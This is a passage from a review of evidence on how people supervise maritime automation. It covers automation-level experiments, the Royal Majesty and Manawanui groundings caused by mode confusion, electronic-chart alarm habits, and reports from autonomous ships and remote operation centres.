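The benefit in routine work is clear, but the costs are less certain. Neither the fall in awareness nor the fall in performance after a breakdown would be statistically significant under the more usual two-sided tests. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of lost awareness, so its measure of awareness is partly a measure of performance.

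The losses appeared much greater when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On a ship, this is the difference between a display that marks a vessel as a collision risk and a system that also chooses the turn. Among experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure seems to rest on only two experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Both came from members of the team that carried out the meta-analysis.

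Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) questioned whether data like these could guide the design of complex workplaces. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant.

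Eight crews used a computerised system that helped them carry out operating procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The crews were supposed to close another valve to stop the plant from cooling too quickly and losing coolant. The degree of automation made no significant difference to their performance or response times, but their measured awareness was better with more automation (p = 0.01).

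Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in the valve, not in the procedure system. An assistant that works correctly might well help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere in the plant, and that would not contradict the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness. After each run, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews may have been too few, and that the experiment couldn't detect a trade-off because it didn't measure routine performance.

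Their remaining objection concerns the operators' opinions, which did fit the lumberjack effect. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't suffered. The operators may have felt this way because the system was new to them, but experienced operators may also sense that they would struggle in a harder situation than the one they had just faced.

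In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, at 94%. This answers the complaint about the number of crews well, but more data on stuck valves can't show what happens when the procedure system gives a wrong instruction.

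In later exchanges, the two researchers argued that most experiments define automation failure too narrowly, as a sudden and unexplained loss of a function. This criticism is fair. In several aircraft accidents, the automation worked as designed but acted on false sensor data. The drifting compass in Chan's 2024 experiments is a maritime example of this kind of failure. The researchers' group has begun to study such failures in nuclear plants.

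The stuck valve was a milder test, however, because it made the automation stop instead of continuing with incorrect information about the plant. For the crew, this was closer to a handover than to a takeover. The nearest equivalent at sea is a jammed rudder that the system reports. A fishing boat that the system has missed is a harder problem, because the automation continues as normal.

The two findings are therefore compatible. More automation may help professionals deal with a fault in the ship's machinery while making them slower to notice a fault in the automation. The performance data in the meta-analysis came from complete breakdowns that forced people to work by hand, so there is little evidence on either side about automation that fails silently.

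### Railway signallers with years of experience

Both sides of this dispute rely on experiments. In work published in 2018, researchers from Dublin and Nottingham instead watched railway signallers at four British control centres who had used automation in their daily work for at least five years. Their system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The signallers could switch it off, but more often they left it on and overrode particular decisions.

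The researchers observed 21 signallers over 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Among individuals, monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% of a session and intervention from 1% to 19%, even though signallers at the same workstation saw nearly the same trains.

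Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. The researchers compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. The eight trusted the system more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence.

Laboratory research had usually found that trust depends most on a system's reliability and competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more in real, safety-critical work, and that trust there may differ fundamentally from trust in a laboratory.

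The contrast could have a simpler explanation. Laboratory researchers often vary reliability on purpose, so differences in reliability can affect trust. The signallers all used the same well-established system and broadly agreed about what it could do: all of them thought it performed well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. If everyone rates a system's reliability the same, those ratings can't explain why some people intervene more than others, even if reliability is important. It would surely have mattered a great deal if the system had begun to send trains the wrong way.

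The ranking of the different parts of trust is also uncertain. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, for a total of 57 tests. Nine results were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. Seven of the nine concerned intervention, where chance would produce about one, so trust and intervention are probably linked. It is less certain that understanding is the part of trust most strongly linked to intervention, because the questionnaire had three statements about understanding and only one about feedback, which also distinguished the groups.

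A single 90-minute session may also be a poor guide to a person's habits. The researchers happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation, and the signaller intervened far more on one day than the other, although both days ran smoothly.

Still, the study observed people who knew from years of use how the automation behaves, which no ship simulator experiment has done. None of them left the workstation for more than three minutes, so years of mostly successful automation had not stopped them from watching, though they may have been more careful with an observer beside them. The researchers also didn't judge whether each intervention was necessary, so the results show that participants relied on the automation but not whether their reliance was well calibrated.

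### What a simulator changes

Ship simulators differ from real operations in several ways, and some of the resulting errors have a predictable direction.

| Difference in the simulator | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Nobody can be hurt or lose a job | Operators take more risks, and intervene more freely where a needless intervention would be costly at work |
| Runs last minutes or an hour, not a whole watch | Operators miss fewer faults, because they have less time to become bored or tired |
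| Participants expect something to go wrong | Operators notice faults sooner and also intervene needlessly more often |
| The system is new to participants | Operators make more beginners' mistakes, but have had no time to become complacent or to learn the system's weaknesses |
| Sensor data are usually perfect | The automation looks more reliable than it would be in rain or rough seas, and its displays look easier to use |

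The effect of low stakes is the hardest to predict. A simulator preserves some sense of danger, since American researchers found that experienced mariners' heart rates generally rose when they faced a possible collision in one. But real danger could make an operator more careful or cause them to freeze, and the Busan comparison can't show which, because it measured heart rates, not decisions.

Imperfect sensor data affect people as well as machines. Real radar shows false echoes from waves and rain, so the automation may raise alarms about objects that aren't there. After a few weeks of these, an operator might start to ignore a type of alarm that participants in a simulation without false echoes take seriously.

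Simulators on land can't fully reproduce a ship's movement. This common objection carries less weight for remote operators than for officers aboard, because remote operators also sit in a still room and look at screens. A simulated control room can therefore look almost identical to a real one, and the main remaining differences are stakes, boredom, expectation and experience.

Three of the differences in the table (short runs, expected faults and clean data) tend to make operators look better at noticing failures than they would be in service. A poor result under these favourable conditions is therefore more informative than a good one. In both of Chan's 2024 experiments, 70% of participants never reacted to the compass drift, although they knew researchers were watching. The rate could still be lower in service, because participants were alone on an unfamiliar bridge, whereas officers at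 sea might have a lookout beside them and know their own ship's instruments.

Simulator studies can also miss a real benefit because their participants are alert. Suppose a display raises the share of operators who notice a fault at sea from 40% to 60%. In a simulator, where everyone expects a fault, the figures might be 90% and 95%. The display still helps, but the gain is 5 percentage points instead of 20, and an experiment with 30 people would almost certainly miss it. Researchers who find that a display made no difference should check whether nearly everyone noticed the fault without it.

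### Rare and dangerous events

Simulators remain the only practical way to study failures that are very rare or too dangerous to stage at sea. If a system mishandles one encounter in 1,000, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 encounters on real ships to see 30 operators each face one failure. The failures would also differ, so it would be hard to tell whether an operator did badly or had a harder case.

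In a simulator, all 30 participants can face the same failure in an afternoon. The researchers also know the true position and course of every vessel, which they need to score SAGAT answers. At sea, they would have to reconstruct these from instruments that may have been wrong.

Researchers could still test a simulator's validity at sea without creating danger. On a working ship with a second officer keeping a full lookout, they could remove the system's marker from a distant buoy that posed no risk and time how long the operator took to notice. They could then repeat the test with the same operators in a simulator of the same waters, which was not possible in the corvette study. If the times matched, there would be more reason to trust the simulator's times for dangerous failures too, although the test would probably not capture the effect of fear.

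## Accidents on crewed ships whose officers misread the automation

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a ship's officers saw and did before a grounding. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995, and the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui in 2024. In both cases, the officers were wrong about which mode the automation was in. A mode is a setting that determines how a system works, such as autopilot or manual steering. Acting on a false belief about the current mode is called mode confusion.

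### Thirty-three hours on estimated positions

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the grounding to a loose cable on the satellite antenna. The signal first failed at 12:52, came back briefly and disappeared for good at about 13:11.

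The satellite receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. An east-north-easterly wind helped push the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot. When the ship ran aground, it was 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

The receiver chirped for one second when it changed mode, and from then on it displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" in much smaller characters than the rest of the status information. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

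The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions. The autopilot therefore steered by the receiver's estimated positions, and the map on the radar screen continued to show the ship on its planned track.

The autopilot's position alarm also failed. It was designed to sound if the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief signal problems, and the officers had come to depend on it.

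### The last evening aboard Royal Majesty

| Time on 10 June | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appeared about where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one 15 miles away |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
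| 21:45 | The captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | He said he had, although he hadn't |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered | The second officer switched to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship grounded about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island | The captain had just seen the island on radar and ordered a turn |

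Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers could have discovered the error in several ways. The ship had a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the grounding site. The depth alarm would normally have sounded with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero. The radar in use was set to its 6-mile range, while the 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the satellite receiver, so the chart repeated the error.

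The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off track by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

The watch officers' awareness first failed at level 1 (perception). All three testified that they knew the two codes but had not seen them on this voyage, although they read the position from the same small screen. Later failures were mostly at level 2 (comprehension). The chief officer detected a buoy but misidentified it, and the second officer knew about the red lights but did not realise that they were on land. As a result, the second officer expected the ship to continue along a deep traffic lane when there was a shoal ahead, which was a failure at level 3 (projection).

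### An autopilot mistaken for a thruster failure

On 5 October 2024, Manawanui was surveying uncharted water beside a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. Two swivelling propellers, called azimuth thrusters, drove and steered the ship. The New Zealand Defence Force's final report, *Court of Inquiry*, uses the ship's voyage recorder to time events to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turned towards land, on a heading of 340 degrees |
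| 18:13:08 | The officer in charge apparently switched from manual steering to autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | He tried to turn to starboard, but the thrusters did not follow |
| 18:15:57 | He reported "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | He ordered the thrusters astern and increased their power |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer reached the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hit the reef at 10.7 knots |
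| 18:27:40 | The crew switched off the autopilot and regained full control |

When the crew tried to stop the ship, the thrusters delivered more power but kept driving it forwards, so it sped up from about 6 knots. It travelled another 365 metres after first hitting the reef. The crew abandoned ship that evening, and everyone survived. The ship caught fire and sank the next morning.

The first step on the ship's checklist for a thruster control failure was to switch from autopilot to manual steering. The second, if that failed, was to remove all thrust from the affected thruster. The crew did neither before the grounding. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports the navy chief's view that the person in control should have checked a panel that shows whether the autopilot is on. An alarm on the electronic chart had been sounding since 18:15:20, but no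 one on the recording comments on it.

The crew knew that the ship was accelerating and not turning, and that they had to stop it. But they had lost track of the mode, a level 1 failure concerning the system, and this led them to the wrong explanation at level 2. The recorder shows a clear difference between the ordered and actual thruster angles, but a broken control could have produced the same difference. At level 3, the crew expected that ordering full power astern would stop the ship.

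Extra people on a bridge offer little protection if they all start from the same mistaken diagnosis. The officer in charge passed on his when he told the arriving commanding officer that the ship was on full astern and not stopping. That accurately described his orders but not what the thrusters were doing. More people joined them after the grounding, yet the autopilot stayed on for almost 10 more minutes.

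### Over-trust without mode confusion, and the reverse

The Royal Majesty's officers made two separate mistakes, misunderstanding the receiver's mode and trusting the map too much. A large sign reading "estimated position" might have alerted even officers who trusted the equipment completely. Officers who routinely compared the receiver's position with Loran-C could have found the error without noticing the change of mode.

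The officers' trust in satellite positions may even have been well calibrated, since the system had been reliable for about three years. They mistakenly extended that trust to positions that no longer came from satellites. An officer filling in a questionnaire that evening might reasonably have rated the satellite system 6 out of 7, and the rating would not have revealed the danger.

Manawanui's crew did not realise the autopilot was steering, so there is no sign that they trusted it too much. They instead distrusted the thrusters, although the Court found no evidence of a power or steering failure.

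The officers probably knew how the modes worked but had lost track of which one was active. The Court inferred from the thrusters' movements that the ship had been in manual steering at 18:04, autopilot at 18:06, manual at 18:11 and autopilot again at 18:13. The officer in charge had evidently managed these changes within the previous ten minutes. When the crew regained control, someone said on the recording, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

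Training may still have mattered. The Court found that this officer had not completed all the courses required for his certification on the ship, and that neither his supervisor on the bridge nor the commanding officer had that certification. More practice could have made the first step of the checklist a habit, though it might not have prevented the lapse.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Training officers to be more sceptical of automation might have helped aboard Royal Majesty, but it could have strengthened the Manawanui crew's belief that something had broken, unless it also taught them to check the mode first.

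### Electronic charts on ordinary voyages

Two accidents can't show whether officers normally use automation this way. *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by the British and Danish accident investigation agencies (MAIB and DMAIB), provides better evidence. It examines ECDIS, the electronic chart system that has replaced paper charts on many ships. According to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, the investigators interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. The UK's Department for Transport explains that they began the study because officers were not using the charts as the designers and standard-setters had intended.

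The charts produced so many alarms, particularly in confined waters, that officers found the alarms distracting. Some disabled or silenced them, while others routinely accepted them without investigating. Both responses defeat the purpose of the alarms. The study cites a 2019 survey by Shipowners, a marine insurer, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigation because of repeated false ones. Third officers were the most likely to agree, at 60%. These are percentages of respondents who said this happened, not of alarms that went uninvestigated.

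Officers relied on the position shown on the chart because it was usually right. Some thought checking it by other means was counterproductive, because it took effort and rarely revealed a discrepancy. Only those who had experienced faulty chart data or an unannounced satellite problem fully understood why the checks were necessary.

Their attitude is understandable. Royal Majesty's owner told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, or about 17,500 times in a year of continuous sailing. If the satellite system fails silently once in that year, nearly every check before the failure will confirm that it is working. These results justify an officer's trust in the system, but they also make checking seem like a waste of time.

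The study also describes a less tiring way to check the ship's position. Officers can lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and spot a position error at a glance, because the coastlines don't match. A second officer on a gas tanker called this overlay the most important feature for navigation. But not every ship had it, and some inspectors still insisted on manually plotted positions. Officers may be better off with a less exact check that they use all the time than with a laborious one that they skip.

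Some users also accepted collision warnings without question, forgetting that the warnings were based on positions broadcast by other ships. Royal Majesty's officers had similarly treated estimated positions as satellite positions.

Accident investigators conducted the study in response to accidents, so they may have been especially alert to bad habits. Their interviews were semi-structured, and the study doesn't report how often each practice occurred. But officers had little reason to exaggerate their bad habits to investigators. The study also reports benefits, such as less work and greater confidence in poor visibility. The *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (2021) from AMSA, Australia's maritime regulator, cites the study's conclusion that users think the charts contribute to safe navigation.

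### Judging officers after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty was near Nantucket will see the red lights, the missing buoy and the pale water as an obvious series of warnings. The second officer encountered them over almost two hours, while a convincing map showed the ship where it was supposed to be. A buoy can be missing from the radar for harmless reasons, and he later said that perhaps the radar had not picked it up.

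The NTSB writes that the officer should have been concerned as soon as he did not see the buoy. This criticism is fair because he was under orders to report a missing buoy to the captain. A rule that existed before the accident gives investigators a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome. By the same standard, it is fair to criticise Manawanui's crew for skipping the checklist, but less fair to say that they should have guessed the cause at once.

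The NTSB avoided hindsight bias when it considered why the Royal Majesty's second officer did not answer a radio call. At about 20:42, the crew of a fishing boat tried to reach a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. They were almost certainly calling the Royal Majesty, but the NTSB judged it reasonable that he did not respond, because the call conveyed no urgency, came amid conversation in Portuguese and gave a position that seemed to belong to another ship.

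Claims about what would have prevented an accident are also hard to support. The NTSB concluded that a correctly set depth alarm would have alerted the second officer in time, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. The alarm probably would have sounded, but he might not have responded to it. He had taken no action on several reports from lookouts, and officers in the British and Danish study routinely dismissed alarms. A simulator experiment could test the claim by giving the alarm to only some officers.

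### The missing count of uneventful voyages

One well-documented accident can prove that a kind of failure happens in real work. The Royal Majesty's three watch officers all held valid certificates, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. Between the first loss of signal and the grounding, the officers each stood three watches and passed on the wrong position at eight changes of watch. Companies therefore cannot safely assume that qualified officers will notice such an error given enough time.

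Accident reports can't show how often officers misread the automation, because they don't count the voyages on which nothing happened. Suppose investigators find that officers had skipped position checks before 80 of 100 groundings. The reports alone can't show whether skipping the checks raised the risk, because that depends on how often officers also skip them on uneventful voyages. If they skip them on 80% of uneventful voyages, skipping them makes no difference to the risk. If they skip them on only 20%, the risk of grounding is about 16 times as high when they do.

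The electronic chart study shows that officers skip checks on ordinary voyages too, but not how often. There is even less evidence about mode confusion. Officers may quite often try to turn with the autopilot on, notice within seconds and switch it off. Nobody is likely to report it unless the ship comes close to danger.

These accidents also cannot show how often officers would make such mistakes with newer equipment. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare independent position receivers and sound alarms that continue until someone responds. MAIB and DMAIB say that users of electronic charts now receive a warning when the satellite signal is lost or becomes less accurate. A repeat of Royal Majesty's failure is therefore less likely, but faked satellite signals may produce a false position without any warning. More warnings also mean more alarms that officers may ignore. Manawanui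 shows that mode confusion was still possible in 2024, but two accidents 29 years apart, on very different ships, do not show whether it is becoming rarer.

### Minutes in a simulator and hours at sea

Royal Majesty sailed for about 33.5 hours between the first loss of signal and the grounding, which is 67 times as long as Chan's 30-minute compass exercise. (NTSB says that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which is closer to the time since departure.)

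A simulation of the first half hour of this failure would miss most of what mattered. At half a knot, the ship would drift only a quarter of a mile. The navigator expected satellite and Loran-C positions to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, so even a careful comparison would have found nothing unusual. Participants could detect the failure only by noticing the receiver's chirp or its two small codes.

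Starting the simulation near the end of the scenario would be better than making the ship drift faster, which would make the error easier to see. A participant could take over the watch at 20:00, with the ship already far off course, from a colleague who sincerely reports having passed the first buoy. The remaining two hours and 25 minutes would fit into an afternoon.

The Manawanui failure would fit easily into an ordinary simulator run, because less than five minutes passed between the switch to autopilot and the grounding. Officers could steer survey lines for an hour, changing modes every few minutes as the real crew did, while a supervisor sometimes asks a question just after a change. Researchers could then count how often officers try to turn with the autopilot on and measure how long they take to notice the mistake. Most would probably correct it within seconds, and accident reports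 leave out such cases.

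## Evidence from autonomous ships and control centres in service

Ships that sail under automation every day could provide a count of voyages on which nothing went wrong, which accident reports lack. By late 2026 several such ships are carrying cargo or passengers, mostly with crews still aboard. But the companies behind them publish news of approvals and demonstrations, not records of what their operators do. A search found no published counts of interventions, alarms or near misses for any of the ships in this table.

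| Ships | People aboard | People ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese (Norwegian cargo ships) | A bridge crew on each | One engineer for all three |
| Olympia Dream Seto, Genbu, Hokuren Maru No. 2 and Mikage (Japanese ferry and cargo ships) | A crew on each | Staff at centres that monitor and support several ships |
| Reach Remote 1 (24-metre Norwegian survey vessel) | Nobody | A remote crew |
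| Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East | Nobody | Operators who watch several vessels and intervene when required |
| Ocean Infinity's large survey ships | A reduced crew | Specialists who run survey equipment and check data |

The last two rows rest on *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, a company statement by an Ocean Infinity executive, Haagensen (2026). He writes that control "isn't removed; it is redistributed", which is a fair description of the whole table but doesn't show how well the redistribution works.

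### One engineer for three ships

The ship Yara Birkeland carries containers of fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. In 2024 the fertiliser company Yara reported that the ship had made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision, but still had three people aboard. Two other ships, Marit and Therese, carry goods across the Oslo fjord for the food wholesaler ASKO. The company Massterly supports all three ships from a remote operation centre in Horten.

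Company accounts can make this centre seem further ahead than it was. Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever*, also from 2024, describes a Massterly manager with "full control" at the centre and three vessels to oversee. Yet according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly's project did not win approval to operate one vessel from shore until July 2025. Approval for two vessels per operator followed that October, and a trial with three began in February 2026. Both accounts may be accurate, since a manager can oversee three ships without holding a formal watch over any of them.

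The engineer's job was the first to move ashore. In June 2026, SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* reported that three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, and that a single chief engineer ashore oversaw all three. Marit still had two people aboard who could take control. The next step is to seek approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

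The trial therefore provides evidence about monitoring the machinery of three ships when each has a bridge crew to talk to, but not about whether one navigator could follow the traffic around all three. The technician on the first three-ship shift told WorkBoat365 that good tools help, but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work", and he will have nobody aboard to ask once the crews leave.

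SINTEF and its partners also demonstrated the supervision of several vessels in the Oslo fjord in May 2026. The shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. If one runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If several need help at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. This is a sensible way to handle overlapping interventions, provided the second crew is free and can catch up in time. SINTEF does not report how long such a transfer takes.

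### Approval in Japan

Japan has gone further in approving autonomous navigation. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, runs MEGURI2040, a project that aims to make half of the country's coastal fleet crewless by 2040. The foundation reports that the project's four demonstration ships passed their inspections between December 2025 and March 2026 (The Nippon Foundation, 2026).

The four ships still have a crew aboard when they operate autonomously. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes them as approved to carry passengers and cargo "without any human pilots under certain conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean that the bridge is empty. The shipping company NYK (2026) explains that there are two inspections. A ship that passes the first still needs human involvement in every task of the navigation system. A ship that passes the second may operate autonomously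 with only its own crew aboard, without the system's developers.

Olympia Dream Seto, the passenger ferry among the four, can carry 500 people on a 70-minute route in western Japan. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) reports that in a demonstration the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route. JST adds that the ferry company will make full use of the system once the crew know it better, so we can't infer from the date of approval how many crossings the system has steered since, or how often the crew stepped in.

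The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* argues that crewless navigation can make shipping safer by reducing human error, which it says accounts for about 80% of marine accidents. This figure covers only cases where people failed. Suppose that human error causes 80 of a fleet's 100 accidents, while crews also stop 200 equipment faults from becoming accidents. Removing the crews might prevent the 80 accidents but allow many of the 200 faults to cause accidents. Nobody has a good estimate of how many faults crews stop, because accident statistics don't include faults that were dealt with in time.

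### How much a quiet year can show

Even complete records would take a long time to become informative. Yara Birkeland sailed about two and a half times a week in 2024, or about 130 voyages a year. If her system mishandled one voyage in 1,000, the first failure would take almost eight years to occur, on average. Olympia Dream Seto makes four round trips a day, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. If she sailed every day and the system steered every crossing, the same failure rate would produce about three failures a year.

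If a ship completes n independent voyages without a failure, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a year without failures, that limit would be one voyage in 43 for Yara Birkeland and about one crossing in 1,000 for Olympia Dream Seto.

When people are aboard, these limits apply to the ship and its crew together. If a captain corrects the automation's bad turn and nobody publishes the correction, outsiders will credit the automation for the lack of incidents.

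If the system mishandled one crossing in 1,000, an officer who shared Olympia Dream Seto's crossings with two other crews would encounter about one failure a year, whereas officers in Storfjorden encountered four in eight runs.

### False alarms and lost connections

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) gives the most detailed account of working remote centres. The researchers visited Nordic ferries, remote operation centres and a pilotage operator, and gathered material from 44 professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work. Both researchers work for ABB, an engineering company with a commercial interest in the subject, although the problems they report do not seem promotional.

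Simulator studies had suggested some of these problems, and evidence from ships in service confirms them. In Man's earlier test of the MUNIN control room, mariners missed the feel of the ship. Engineers on working ferries have since described the same loss more specifically. On board, they notice abnormal sounds or the smell of burning insulation before any reading is high enough to set off an alarm.

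Other problems rarely appear in simulators. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because battery sensors had failed. An alarm that is right half the time is well worth checking if it sounds once a day, but many such alarms spread over several panels become a burden. Engineers on another ferry said that a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. One remote centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation. During another visit to a centre, the researchers saw the connection to a ship fail.

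It also wasn't always clear who was in charge. Some navigators wanted people aboard to keep authority over manoeuvring, at least for now, while an engineer at a remote centre thought the centre should have control from the start. One company planned to move authority ashore in phases but had hardly defined how a transfer would work. In a simulator, the experimenter settles this in the briefing, but in service an operator ashore might see the westbound ship from the crossing described at the start and hesitate, assuming the captain aboard has seen her too.

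Man and Persson's evidence is weaker on supervising several ships. One operator planned for two navigators and an engineer to supervise four to six vessels, but this isn't established practice. Experts and mariners also warned of a "carryover effect", in which someone applies what they know about one ship to another, for instance by remembering the wrong battery level. The idea comes from earlier literature, and the researchers don't describe a case of it. They acknowledge that some findings reflect what people expect of remote centres, since many centres are still under development.

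One centre has a backup operator who watches the rest of the fleet when another operator is busy with a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement could prove fragile with more ships, but nobody has published how often the backup is needed.

### Ferry crews who let the alarm sound

Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* presents fieldwork on how officers use advanced automation on three Norwegian car-ferry routes, with nine days aboard and about 30 informants. The ferries had "auto-crossing", which follows a set route and adjusts course and speed but gives no collision warning and takes no avoiding action. The officers therefore had to watch the traffic as closely as if they were steering.

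They sometimes relied on the system too much, but they also valued it for good reasons. One said that it freed two people on the bridge to keep watch.

Near the dock, an alarm signals the officer to take over. If nobody does, the ferry makes an emergency stop and holds its position. Company procedure required the navigator to take control at any alarm from the system, but in fog some crews deliberately ignored this alarm. They let the ferry stop by itself and used the pause to look around before docking.

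These crews understood the system well enough to use a safety function for a purpose its designers had not intended, although in a control log it would look as if the officer was asleep or confused. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift towards unsafe habits. It seems to me to be some of each, because using the emergency stop this way takes skill, but a crew that regularly relies on it has no further protection if it fails.

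The captains also described a custom that matches scenario 5 in Storfjorden, where a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules required the cruise ship to give way. They told Aalberg that in some waters cruise ships more or less expect ferries to wait, and that a ferry captain who insisted on the rules could end up in danger. The early-career officers in the simulator may not have known this. Captains who work in the same fjord every day might have predicted the ferry's movement and left the system's good plan alone, so the five needless interventions could overstate how often such captains would make that mistake.

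### What officers say about more autonomy

In Aalberg's survey figures, trust in existing automation averaged 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, while trust in increased autonomy averaged 2.19. Some of this gap, though probably not all of it, may come from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. The first figure comes from 2,016 bridge officers, who were asked whether they could rely on the systems they had. The second comes from nearly 7,000 seafarers, who were asked whether more automation would make seafaring safer.

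One explanation, from Norwegian SciTech News, is that officers trust autopilots because they can switch them on and off as they see fit. If so, high trust in today's automation is partly confidence in being able to overrule it, and might not carry over to a system that discourages intervention.

Aalberg and Kongsvik analysed comments from 1,009 officers, who explicitly asked for that ability. The twelve topics in the comments included manual override, backup systems, usable controls and gradual introduction, as well as the fear of lost skills described earlier. Norwegian SciTech News reports that one officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above 4 metres unless it took the "bad weather route" that crewed ships use, and that another asked, "Who will evacuate passengers?"

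These comments come from about half of the 2,016 officers surveyed, who may have had stronger views than the rest. The analysis groups comments by topic, so it can show what officers worry about but not whether the worries are justified. It is still useful to experimenters, because hardly any of the simulator studies described so far included heavy seas, and none asked a supervisor to evacuate a ferry.

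*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) begins to examine that last problem. Its scenario for an uncrewed river ferry combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. The rescuers were professionals, but the remote operator and the passengers were simulated, so the study is not evidence from service.

The public trial of the milliAmpere2 ferry in Trondheim, which Alsos and colleagues reported in 2024, concerned its passengers. Their trust affects whether they board, but it does not show whether an operator ashore would notice a boat that the ferry had missed.

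### Operators of uncrewed vessels

Vessels with nobody aboard would provide the clearest evidence about remote operators, because no crew could correct their mistakes. For *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed people about operating such vessels and used the interviews to develop design and training principles. The principles cover what operators expect of the automation and how they supervise it, process digital information, handle faults and recover the vessel. Lynch linked operators' trust to factors including their own past experience, which is the factor a newcomer in a simulator most obviously lacks.

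Interviews can show how operators explain their decisions, but not how often those decisions are right. Lynch's thesis presents its methods as a way to design systems before they or their users exist, which is a different aim from measuring performance in service.

Lynch drew lessons from an aviation accident, the crash of the uncrewed aircraft WK050, by comparing what happened during its landing attempt with what was supposed to happen. An aircraft crew has far less time to act than the operator of a cargo ship, so the lessons about displays and expectations probably carry over better than those about timing. Man and Persson note that research on remote shipping has relied on expert judgement because real accident data are lacking. A search for this section found no official investigation that described a remote operator's role in an accident with an uncrewed vessel, though such accidents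 may well have happened without a public report.

### Penalties for taking control

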